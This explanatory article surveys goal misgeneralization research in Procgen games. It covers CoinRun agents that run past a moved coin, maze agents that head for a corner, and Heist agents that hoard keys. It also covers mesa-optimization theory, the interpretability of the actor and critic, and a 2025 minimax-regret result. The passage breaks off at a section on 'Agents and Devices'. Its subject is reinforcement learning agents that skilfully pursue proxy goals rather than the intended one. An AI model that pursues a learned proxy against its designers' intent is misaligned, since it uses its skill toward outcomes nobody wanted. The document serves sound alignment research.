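# CoinRun and Procgen Goal Misgeneralization Experiments as Early-Career Alignment Projects

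## Background: the games, the training method and the experiment that researchers asked for

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for in training. The best-known demonstration dates from 2021 and uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from the AI company OpenAI. A team that met through AI Safety Camp, a program that forms groups for research projects on AI risk, trained agents to reach a coin, then moved the coin and found that the agents generally ran to the end of the level anyway. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that optimizing a model for an objective does not guarantee that it will learn to pursue that objective rather than a stand-in. The experiment used small networks and open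 game code, and other newcomers to the field soon reused both the games and the trained agents. Researchers had publicly asked for such an experiment in 2019 and had described in some detail what it should look like.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, which in this case is a video game. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a teaching guide to the field, gives the two other terms a reader needs: a policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the return is the total reward over an episode (one playthrough of a level). Rewards that arrive late usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return of an episode $\tau$ is

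$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected return goes up.

In the CoinRun work, the policy is a neural network that takes in a single 64-by-64-pixel color image and produces two outputs. The actor is a set of probabilities over the available actions, from which the program draws the next move. The critic is a single number that estimates the return still to come. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding RL Vision* that, because the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the critic's number amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay. Their discount factor was 0.999 per step. A good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so a coin the agent is sure to reach is worth about 95 percent of the bonus at 50 steps away and about 61 percent at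 500. In one of their trained networks, the critic's estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape, which happened to be next to a wall, as it would to a coin.

In each round of training, the agent plays for a while, and the training program compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. The program then makes actions more probable if they turned out better than predicted and less probable if they turned out worse, and it moves the critic's predictions toward the actual returns. Most work on these games uses an algorithm of this type, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also discourages large policy changes in any single round.

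Reward affects the agent only through these updates. The image that the network receives doesn't include it, so once training stops, any reward the agent earns has no effect on its behavior. In an unfamiliar level, the agent's behavior comes entirely from whatever computation training left in the network.

### CoinRun and Procgen

OpenAI released CoinRun in 2018 to address the problem of memorization. Researchers at the time commonly tested agents on the same game levels they had trained them on, so a high score could mean that an agent had learned a skill or only that it had memorized a few levels. CoinRun avoids this problem by using a program to generate each level from a numerical seed. There are about four billion seeds, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The agent starts at the far left and must get past pits, saws and pacing enemies to reach a coin at the far right.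 Touching an obstacle kills the agent, and touching the coin gives the only reward in the game. The level ends when either happens or after 1,000 steps.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. A standard small network trained on 100 levels solved 99 percent of those levels and 67 percent of the new ones. The gap stayed substantial until the training set reached about 4,000 levels and was still noticeable at 16,000.

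CoinRun then became the first game in a larger suite, Procgen, which OpenAI released in December 2019. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the suite's 16 open-source games with generated levels. The games share one image format and one set of 15 actions, so the same training code runs on all of them. Agents overfit small training sets in almost all of the games, and closing the performance gap between training levels and new ones took as many as 10,000 training levels. A full training run of 200 million steps took about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) plus 60 processor-hours. An easy setting, meant for people with little computing power, cut the GPU time to about three hours.

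Two games besides CoinRun matter for what follows. In Maze, a mouse has to find the only piece of cheese in a randomly generated maze, which can be from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. In Heist, the player must steal a gem from behind a network of locks in up to three colors, each of which opens only with a key of the same color. It turned out to matter that the keys the player holds appear in the top right corner of the screen.

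CoinRun's level generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles, but not the coin's position relative to the rest of the level. This fixed placement keeps the game simple and is harmless in a test of memorization. However, a benchmark score cannot distinguish an agent that looks for the coin from one that ignores it and just keeps going right, because both would score nearly the same on training levels and new test levels.

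### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

A new CoinRun level from the usual generator is unfamiliar to the agent, but it comes from the same distribution as the training levels, meaning the same range of situations in the same proportions. An agent is out of distribution when it faces situations from a different range. For example, a level with the coin on a platform halfway along is out of distribution for an agent that has only seen coins at the right-hand wall.

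An agent that does badly in the new environment may die, get stuck or wander about, achieving no goal at all. This is a capability failure, and until 2021 most research on generalization dealt with such failures or did not distinguish them from others. Alternatively, the agent may avoid every pit and enemy but run past the coin to the far wall. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by this second pattern, in which the agent gets low reward in the new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward. In their terms, the intended objective is the reward the designers chose (reaching the coin), and the behavioral objective is the reward that would explain the agent's behavior (say, moving right). Moving right is a proxy goal because it earns the same reward as going for the coin in training, but not in the new environment.

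Both failures can produce the same low score, so an experimenter has to look at the agent's behavior as well as its score. The risks also differ. An incompetent agent causes accidents, while an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use all of its skill to reach states that nobody wanted, and the harm it can do grows with that skill.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, the better-known problem in which the reward is badly written and the agent learns the wrong behavior because it is rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that an agent may pursue an undesired goal even when the specification is correct. Rohin Shah coined the term "goal misgeneralization". The 2021 team first used "objective robustness failure" and later switched, partly to avoid two names for one phenomenon.

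### Inner alignment

In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the theory paper that prompted the experiments. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network. They argue that the network it settles on might occasionally run a search of its own, which they call mesa-optimization, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

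A network of that kind would have an objective that no programmer wrote, and training would have favored that objective only because it produced good scores on the training data. Inner alignment is the problem of making the trained system's objective match the one it was trained on. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. The outer problem hardly arises in CoinRun, since the agent is rewarded for getting the coin, which is what the designers want it to do.

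In their toy example, which has the same structure as the later experiments, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and the reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On those mazes the reward is identical to "1 for reaching something red". If the agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and some red objects, it might go to the doors, go just as reliably to the red objects, or fail altogether. There is no way to tell which from its training record.

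Hubinger and his coauthors argued from theory and offered no working example. They assumed that internal search gives a system a coherent objective, but noted in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was either necessary or sufficient for one. This question became practical as soon as people began to plan experiments.

### The request of 2019

By early September 2019 Evan Hubinger had posted *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of experiments for others to try, written during a period of research at OpenAI. In one entry, which comes close to specifying the later work, he proposed training an agent in an environment where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, testing it where those objectives diverge, and looking for a proxy that the agent pursues competently at the expense of the true reward. He wanted this experiment because it would show which proxies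 models tend to pick up, and because a clear demonstration would help persuade people that inner alignment was a real issue. He told anyone interested in starting that "you don't need my permission", and asked only for credit and for news of the results.

On September 23 he followed this with a full proposal for the experiment he most wanted to see, written so that someone with a machine learning background could take it on without first reading all of the theory. In his example, an agent trains on small mazes where a green arrow marks the end, and then meets a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. The agent may get lost, reach the end as intended, or navigate expertly to the arrow. One reader commented that on seeing the larger maze they had been unsure whether the agent was supposed to find the arrow or the exit. The agent's training leaves this unclear too, because the arrow and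 the exit were always in the same place.

The proposed experiment was to train an agent with a standard algorithm such as PPO, then test it where the possible proxies would lead to different behavior. Most of the proposal was about choosing the environment. Hubinger warned that the result could easily be trivial. If an experimenter builds a game in which two rewards are exactly equivalent during training, it is unsurprising if the agent ends up following the unintended one. He thought this observation captured a good part of the problem, but he wanted to show that the problem also arises in environments not rigged to produce it. The environment therefore had to be natural and rich in proxies, but the proxies had to be few and obvious enough that an experimenter could guess them and build a test for each. Ideally, it would also allow a check on his hunch that models drift toward proxies that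 are easier to optimize or simpler to express in terms of the model's input. He expected the search for such an environment to take a significant part of the project, leaned toward some kind of physics sandbox, and offered to help anyone who wanted to try.

Within days, Matthew Barnett posted a game in which an agent walks through a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by stepping on it, each key can open any one chest, and only opening chests gives reward. In training, chests are plentiful and keys scarce, so an agent that just gathers keys will come across enough chests to do well. In testing, keys are plentiful and chests scarce. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which served people well when food was scarce and now often harms them. To make the assessment less subjective, he suggested checking whether the trained agent behaved more like a hand-written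 program that collects keys as efficiently as possible or one that opens chests as efficiently as possible.

The comments on his post raised a problem with the design. An agent that can see the whole maze might learn to fetch the nearest key and take it to the nearest chest, which works under either proportion of keys to chests. The failure therefore seemed more likely if the agent could see only a small area around itself. The 2021 team built a version of the game, and its agents took detours to collect keys they didn't need.

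### Where Hubinger and Shah disagreed

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had recently drafted a proposal that overlapped heavily with Hubinger's. He also wanted an agent whose capabilities carry over while its objective does not, and found it uninteresting to construct two identical rewards on purpose. He did not plan to run the experiment soon and invited others to do it, asking only that they tell him to avoid duplicated work.

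Shah disagreed with Hubinger about internal search. Hubinger held that a model has an objective that could fail to generalize only if it does some search internally. Shah replied that a network can learn rules of thumb that look nothing like search and still work in new settings, and that an observer can infer an objective from behavior alone. If Hubinger was right, the experimenter needed an architecture capable of learning search, perhaps with an optimization procedure built in as a layer, and a positive result from a plain network would be open to doubt, whereas if Shah was right, an ordinary game-playing network would be enough.

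The 2021 team took Shah's approach, using plain feedforward networks and judging them by their behavior. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. This seems the right reading. The experiment showed that researchers can demonstrate the failure without first establishing what happens inside the network, and it left open whether these networks search at all.

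Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about how realistic the environment should be. Shah cared about convincing machine learning researchers, so he wanted something much closer to the real world, such as the building game Minecraft. Hubinger listed Minecraft as one possibility but was also willing to consider a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. Shah suspected that existing networks would not learn general skills in simple environments, though they might in complex ones with enough data. If only the arrow's position changed at test time, he thought the agent would more likely than not still find its way to one target or the other. If the maze also grew, he expected a simple capability failure. Hubinger wanted to learn which proxies networks favor, but Shah thought there were so many possible wrong goals that knowing which ones turned up would be of limited use.

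OpenAI released the *Procgen Benchmark* on December 3, 2019, ten weeks after Hubinger's proposal. Its games are very different from Minecraft and would not have met Shah's standard of realism. They did address his doubt about skills, because a generator supplies as many levels as an agent needs to become competent on levels it has never seen. CoinRun only partly avoids the charge of triviality. During training, going right and going for the coin earn the same reward, which is the equivalence Hubinger had warned about. But OpenAI put the coin at the far right while building a test of memorization, not to make agents learn the wrong goal.

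## The CoinRun experiment of 2021

A team of five from AI Safety Camp ran the kind of experiment Hubinger had asked for, with advice from Hubinger and Shah. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), described agents trained on versions of three Procgen games. A revised and longer version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. CoinRun gave the clearest result. Shah singled it out in his 2021 comments on the work because the agent so plainly keeps its skills while its objective fails to carry over.

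### Training the agent, then moving the coin

The team trained its agent on CoinRun as OpenAI had released it, with the coin, worth 10 points, always at the far right next to the end wall. The agent learned from 100,000 generated levels on the game's hard setting, playing 256 copies at once for a total of 200 million steps. The actor and the critic shared image-processing layers. The network had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so once a coin left the screen, the agent had no record of passing it.

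For the test, the team moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach and left the obstacles, enemies and end wall unchanged. A playthrough can end in three ways. The agent may touch the coin, on purpose or by luck. It may reach the end of the level without the coin, which the team counted as goal misgeneralization. Or it may die or get stuck before reaching either, which is a capability failure.

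The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end wall. It sometimes ran into the coin on the way, but it often ran under or jumped over it, and it avoided pits and enemies as well as before. Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds. Only the coin ends a level successfully, so the level continues when the agent reaches the wall without it. Shah describes the agent running to the right-hand end and jumping. The AI company DeepMind later repeated the experiment with the same result. In its *CoinRun videos*, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end and stays there until the level times out with zero reward.

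For comparison, Langosco and colleagues also describe a capability failure in the same game in their conference slides. When they changed the contrast of the image the agent sees, its skills failed to transfer. The score is low in both cases, but only the agent with the moved coin still plays well.

The training images may help explain why the agent never goes back for a coin it has missed. The game keeps the agent in the center of the picture, and *Understanding RL Vision* points out that in ordinary CoinRun, coins never appear in the left half. An agent that has just run past a coin therefore sees a kind of image that did not occur in training, and it has had no practice in turning around.

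In the first version of the paper, the team described the learned goal as reaching the far right end of the level. In the conference version, they described it as moving right and wrote that the behavior "demonstrates" this goal, which they changed to "suggests" in a later revision. "Suggests" is better because the basic test can't distinguish between several goals that would all take the agent past the coin, including heading for a tall, left-facing wall. The team needed further experiments to tell these goals apart.

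### The invisible coin

CoinRun levels are fairly narrow, so an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. Suppose an agent collects 40 coins in 100 altered levels. It may be pursuing coins to some degree, or it may be hitting all of them by accident. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know how many coins an agent that ignores them would collect.

Langosco and colleagues estimated the base rate of failure for an agent that pays no attention to coins by measuring how often their agent collected a coin it could not see. An invisible coin can't attract or repel the agent, so the agent collects it only by accident. The team drew this base rate as a line across their plot of failure rates.

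Even when every training level had its coin at the end, the agent's rate of goal misgeneralization in the altered levels was slightly below the invisible-coin baseline. The common summary that the agent ignores coins is therefore a little too strong.

DeepMind's replication suggests otherwise. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues tested an agent trained in the default game over 1,000 episodes per condition and found nearly identical average rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible. They concluded that the agent got its rewards by randomly hitting coins on its way to the end, with no sign that it steered toward them.

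The two groups trained separate agents, which could account for the difference, and they also used different measures. DeepMind measured average reward, which reflects the number of coins collected. The 2021 team's plot counts playthroughs in which the agent reaches the end without the coin. That number can fall because the agent picks up more coins or because it dies or gets stuck more often when a coin appears somewhere unfamiliar. The conference version doesn't show which happened, because it counts deaths in the training levels but missed coins in the altered ones. The results suggest that the agent was at most weakly attracted to a visible coin.

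### A few misplaced coins in training

The team next tested how much variety in training was needed to change the outcome. They trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. In the first version of the paper, the share of random levels was 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent, and the conference version extended the range to 20 percent. The team then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly.

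A commenter on the team's write-up, adamShimi, read the plot as showing that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, cut the frequency of goal misgeneralization to about a third. Larger shares reduced it further.

The effect is striking because the agent had so little to gain. Consider an agent that always survives and always runs right. Let $p$ be the share of random levels in training and $m$ the chance that the agent misses a randomly placed coin. Its average reward is

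$$10\,(1 - pm),$$

against 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. At $p = 0.02$ the difference can be no more than 0.2 points, or 2 percent of the available reward. But in ordinary levels the two policies earn the same, so training has no reason to prefer either one. Only the random levels separate them, and there the difference always favors the coin. A small but consistent advantage, repeated over 200 million steps, was evidently enough to move the agent most of the way.

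adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins rose, and guessed at a threshold effect: a few random coins might teach the agent that running right is not enough before it has become competent at anything more complicated. There is a simpler possibility. Coins in odd places may just be harder to reach safely than the end of the level, so an agent that tries to get them takes more risks. The plot can't distinguish the two.

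Shah and colleagues moved the coin in every training level but kept it within a limited stretch at the right-hand end, rather than scattering coins across the whole level in a few cases. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. In the accompanying videos, it also still dodges obstacles and monsters.

In one respect, this result is stronger than the 2 percent finding. The 2021 agents had seen some levels just like the test levels, with coins near the start or in the middle, while DeepMind's agent had never seen a coin in the first four fifths of a level. It had learned only that the coin and the end wall could be some distance apart, but the goal it learned from this worked across the whole level.

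Both experiments show that agents of this kind can learn to go for the coin, but that they learn a different goal when the training levels don't distinguish the two. The experiments are less useful to a designer who doesn't already know which unintended goal an agent is likely to learn, because the experimenters knew to vary the coin's position.

### What the actor and the critic had learned

An agent's behavior shows only what its actor does, because the critic does not choose the agent's moves. The critic could in principle rate a coin highly while the actor runs past it. In their post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) asked whether this was happening or whether both the actor and the critic ignored a coin that was not in its usual place.

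The analysis the researchers found clearest tracked the critic's value estimate through one playthrough of an altered level. The estimate rose much more when the end wall was nearly within reach than when the coin was in view. They thought it plausible, though not certain, that the coin also had some effect. One playthrough is weak evidence, and adamShimi asked whether they had tried several.

The team also made attribution maps, which use the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to each pixel to show how much the estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly. The signs of these gradients were hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws kill the agent, but they sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. Koch and colleagues therefore looked only at the size of the effect. The end wall had a large effect in both ordinary and altered levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws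 had a large effect only occasionally. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

A more direct test compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The critic had learned a location proxy, associating high value more with the end of the level, where the wall is, than with the coin.

If the actor had learned the same thing, it would be heading for the wall. To check, the team changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or turn around after passing it, while one that simply moves right should keep going. The agent passed through in 114 of 114 cases, so the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be more than about 3 percent.

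So the two parts of the network had learned different proxies. The critic assigned high value to the end of the level, while the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues list this mismatch among their main contributions. It makes sense because the two parts are trained to do different things. The critic is trained to predict reward, and in ordinary levels, seeing the end wall is an excellent sign that reward is only a few steps away. The actor is trained to choose moves, and because the levels always run from left to right, moving right is nearly always a good choice, whatever is in view.

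The permeable wall test is also limited, because training levels ended as soon as the agent reached the coin, so the agent never had reason to stop at a wall or return to one. Training therefore gave it no more practice for what to do beyond the wall than for what to do after passing a coin. This matters less under the team's notion of a behavioral objective, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. The agent's behavior at the wall fit the goal "move right" rather than "go to the wall", and the network need not represent either goal internally. But anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic alone would have predicted the wrong behavior.

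### An earlier network that could detect coins

A year earlier, *Understanding RL Vision* had seemed to show that a CoinRun agent values coins. The researchers trained a network with five image-processing layers for about 2 billion steps, until it failed about 1 level in 200, and then looked for the objects it recognized. The third layer detected most of the objects they could identify.

Their main tool was a method called integrated gradients. Let $a$ be the activations of a layer, meaning the numbers it computes for a given image, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns those numbers into the critic's estimate. The method assigns to the activations the contributions

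$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha\right) \odot a,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In effect it turns the layer up from zero to its actual level and credits each number with its part of the resulting change in the estimate. The contributions add up exactly to $F(a) - F(0)$. The researchers then used a second technique to group them into a few recurring features, and labeled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most.

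One of these features responded to coins, and it usually raised the critic's estimate. Others responded to buzzsaws, enemies and long left-facing walls. The natural interpretation was that the network detects the coin and associates it with reward.

The article itself contained reasons for caution. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could weight them in many different ways and produce much the same estimate. In the article's example, the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The coin feature also responded strongly to a small white square in the corner of the image, which the game displays when the agent is moving right at full speed.

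The researchers tested some of their features by intervention. When they edited the network to blind it to buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 percent to 12.76 percent, with hardly any change in its other failures. A second edit did the same for enemies moving left. They made no such edit for the coin, so the evidence that the coin mattered came from attribution to the critic, which doesn't choose the agent's moves.

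jbkjr and Langosco checked whether this published network shared their own agent's failure by running it in their altered levels. It behaved the same way: unless it happened to run into the coin, it ignored it and continued to the end. A network with an identifiable coin detector could thus still run past coins.

They also applied the article's tools to the altered levels, where the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. When they recomputed the features from images with randomly placed coins, they no longer found a single clean coin feature. Several features instead combined coins with other things, such as buzzsaws or colored ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to coins in some way, and its response seemed to depend on the coins' surroundings.

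Jacob Hilton, the main author of *Understanding RL Vision*, replied under the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His objections concerned the interpretability analysis:

- There are two versions of CoinRun. The published network had trained on the original, which paints the agent's speed into the top left corner as gray squares. The altered levels came from the Procgen version, which has no such squares. The network was therefore further from its training conditions than the team had realized, and the missing squares could have affected the results along with the moved coin.
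- The team used the altered levels twice, both to pick out the most important features and to measure how much each contributed. The original coin feature might still contribute something in those levels, but too little to be selected. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on altered ones.
- A drop in the coin's contribution has two possible causes. The early layers may respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers may give that response less weight. He expected a mixture of both and thought it would be interesting to check.
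- The image patches used to label a feature are the most extreme examples. A feature that gives only a little weight to coins can still show coins in most of its patches. His own article had a similar case, a feature that often responded to platforms although all its sample patches showed buzzsaws.

The objections do not undermine the behavioral result. An agent that reaches the end of the level without its speed squares is evidently still competent, and it still misses the coin. The objections do weaken any claim about why the coin's contribution fell, because the analysis changed the game version, the coin's position and the set of features at the same time. Hilton pointed out that his article's supplementary material included trained networks for both versions of the game, so someone could separate the effect of the game version from the other two. In later tests, the team avoided most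 of this problem by using its own agent and changing what the agent saw or could walk through.

### Whether the result was trivial

A reader may still find the main result unsurprising, since the coin was always at the end of the level in training. Hubinger anticipated this objection in 2019.

The ambiguity was already in the standard game, and the 2021 team altered only the test. The published network is even stronger evidence that nobody had added it deliberately. OpenAI's researchers had trained that network for an unrelated study, with a different architecture and ten times as many steps, and it also ran past the coins. People had been unintentionally training and studying agents with this flaw.

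That answers the suspicion that the experimenters rigged the training, but the training was still completely ambiguous, and it is unreasonable to expect an agent to learn a distinction it never saw. Koch and colleagues accepted this and argued that the ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. They compared it to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer someone's goal from their behavior and typically finds that many goals fit. Similarly, many reward functions fit everything that happened to the agent in training. Real tasks probably contain many such coincidences, and their designers will notice only some of them.

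Two of the findings go beyond what the ambiguous reward alone would predict. First, all ten seeds produced agents that run right, although the reward was also consistent with seeking the coin. The team hypothesized that agents learn to run right because it is so simple to express in terms of actions. Second, the failure persisted when coins were placed randomly in 2 percent of the training levels. Running right no longer earned the full reward, yet the agents still missed the coin about a third as often as before. Hubinger's complaint was about rewards that are exactly equivalent in training, but the failure also occurred in these runs, where the rewards differed.

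The implications for more capable systems are less clear. A commenter on the post *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly* argued that an AI able to do science would notice, when it first encountered a misplaced coin, that its past evidence couldn't distinguish between two hypotheses. The 2021 agent couldn't do this because it had no memory and had stopped learning. The objection is a fair warning against assuming that every future system will share the agent's limitations. But a system that notices the ambiguity still has to care about resolving it as its designers would want, and it may already be pursuing one of the two goals.

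The experiment also doesn't show how common the problem is, because the team was looking for a case and knew which object to move. Shah and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in many of their own examples, which they had designed to show the failure. They suggested a more systematic study that would take the features that stay fixed throughout training, vary each one at test time, and count what fraction leads to goal misgeneralization.

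## The fixed-cheese maze, keys and chests, and a formal definition

The CoinRun agent had learned to move in one direction. Using the same training method, the team also produced a maze agent that learned to go to a particular place and a keys-and-chests agent that learned to collect keys, which it needed only to open chests. These cases are less well known than CoinRun, but they show more about how a proxy can survive training when it doesn't match the reward exactly. The team also wrote a formal definition of the failure for the conference version.

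### Cheese in the corner

Procgen's Maze normally puts the cheese at a random spot. Following Hubinger's proposal, Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top right corner. They trained an agent on this version, then tested the agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The team's first write-up grouped the maze behavior with CoinRun, as a simple preference for certain moves. The conference version calls it a location proxy, which fits better because the path to the top right corner of a maze often leads left or down, and an agent that only moved up and right would get stuck.

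The charge of triviality is harder to answer here than in CoinRun, because OpenAI had put the coin at the end of every level for its own reasons, while the team itself fixed the cheese in the corner. A further experiment, which David Krueger proposed after joining the project, partly addresses this. The team placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top right corner and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. At width 1, the cheese is always in the corner. At width 5, the corner is only one of up to 25 possible places, so an agent that goes there and stops will miss the cheese in most training mazes.

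As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. One would expect a proxy to disappear once it starts to reduce reward in training, and in CoinRun a few misplaced coins had removed most of the problem.

The result would be less puzzling if the agents had learned to head for the corner until the cheese is close and then take the cheese, rather than simply to go to the corner. This rule finds the cheese in every training maze, at worst after a short detour, so training does little to change it. When the cheese is far from the corner, the same rule leads the agent away from it. As the region grows to cover most of the maze, the rule becomes the intended one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini,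 Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found that the agent from the size 5 region sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, which fits this explanation.

A mixed rule of this kind could also explain why DeepMind's CoinRun agent, trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level, later collected coins anywhere. An agent running right comes near almost every coin, so "run right until a coin appears, then take it" works across the whole level. DeepMind's agent may therefore have kept a preference for moving right that the test didn't reveal. In a maze, by contrast, the cheese may lie down a branch that the route to the corner never approaches.

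### When an imperfect proxy can survive

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out a general condition under which training can tolerate an imperfect proxy. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose more than some amount $C$ of the true reward. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training and $\beta$ their share in the new environment, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so in training it falls short of the best possible average by at most $\alpha$. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of it, and

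$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then the proxy-seeking agent is among those that training might produce. In the new environment, this agent falls short of the best by more than $\beta C$. The theorem shows only that the failure is possible, because it includes no model of which agents a training algorithm tends to find.

Their experiments address some of what the theorem leaves out. They used a simplified rebuild of the maze, 13 squares across, with the cheese normally in the top left corner. Ordinary training kept producing corner-seeking agents until about 10 percent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. They also confined the displaced cheese to a region around the corner, from 1 to 13 squares across, and ordinary training did badly at every size.

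That last result is compatible with the 2021 one, in which a larger region helped, because the training mazes differed. The 2021 team drew the cheese's position from the region in every training maze, whereas the 2025 team did so in only some mazes and left the cheese exactly in the corner in the rest. Wide variation seems to help little if it is rare. For the same reason, the theorem alone does not explain the 2021 result. At size 5, most training mazes count against "go to the corner", and only a mixed rule like the one above would still do well.

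The commenter on the team's first write-up, adamShimi, thought that going to a corner was a more complicated goal than moving right, and so closer in complexity to the intended goal. He guessed that fewer examples might therefore be enough to correct it. The 10 percent threshold suggests instead that the maze needs more correction than CoinRun, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

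### Keys and chests

The team adapted Heist to build Barnett's game, in which only opening a chest earns reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests at test time.

The trained agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The detours earned no reward and took time, which lowers the discounted return. Occasionally the agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

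Langosco and colleagues also report a much lower average return in the test levels than in training. The difference is hard to interpret without knowing how many chests the agent could have opened, which is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem by using 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones, so the agent could open at most three chests in either. Their agents also collected too many keys until about 10 percent of training levels had plentiful keys. This happened even though the agents could see the whole maze, which commenters on Barnett's proposal had thought might be enough to prevent the failure.

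Unlike the corner of a maze, keys are a means to the reward, because an agent must collect some to open chests. But collecting keys doesn't match the reward exactly in training, since an agent that collected keys and never visited a chest would earn nothing. The team described the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which earns a high reward as long as chests are plentiful.

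The team suggested that the agent may have learned this goal because picking up keys happens more often than opening chests. This is plausible given how training works. The game gives no reward for a key, but in the training levels the number of keys limits how many chests the agent can open, so each key it picks up makes another opened chest likely. A critic that predicts reward well should therefore raise its estimate when the agent gets a key. Training then makes the moves that led to the key more probable, much as if the key itself had earned a reward. With ten keys and three chests, a fourth key is useless, but the agent is no longer learning, so it keeps collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

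adamShimi suggested a different description of the agent: collect all the keys, then open all the chests. He asked whether the agent did go on to open every chest when it was not stuck trying to reach its inventory. The answer matters, because an agent of this kind would still get all the chests in the end. It would be pursuing the intended objective in a wasteful order, and only discounting or the time limit would reduce its return. The episodes in which the agent chased its own inventory count against his description, but they were occasional. For the rest, the team's account of the behavior is compatible with both.

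Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it difficult even to write the proxy down as a reward function. The function could give a small reward for each chest and a larger one for each key, but there is no obvious right ratio. Detours to collect keys are not conclusive evidence of the proxy either, because the best policy for opening chests quickly sometimes picks up two keys in a row, if the second is nearby and saves a longer trip later. To find the best achievable return in a level, they had a program check all 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect three keys and open three chests. As a rough measure of the proxy, they counted the keys an agent was carrying, since an agent with more than three keys in a level with three chests has certainly collected too many.

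### Agents and devices

So far the team had distinguished a wrong goal from no goal by watching the agent play. To define the difference formally, it turned to a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The paper starts from Dennett's observation that one can predict a thing's behavior either from its mechanism or by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Mechanics works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its network's weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

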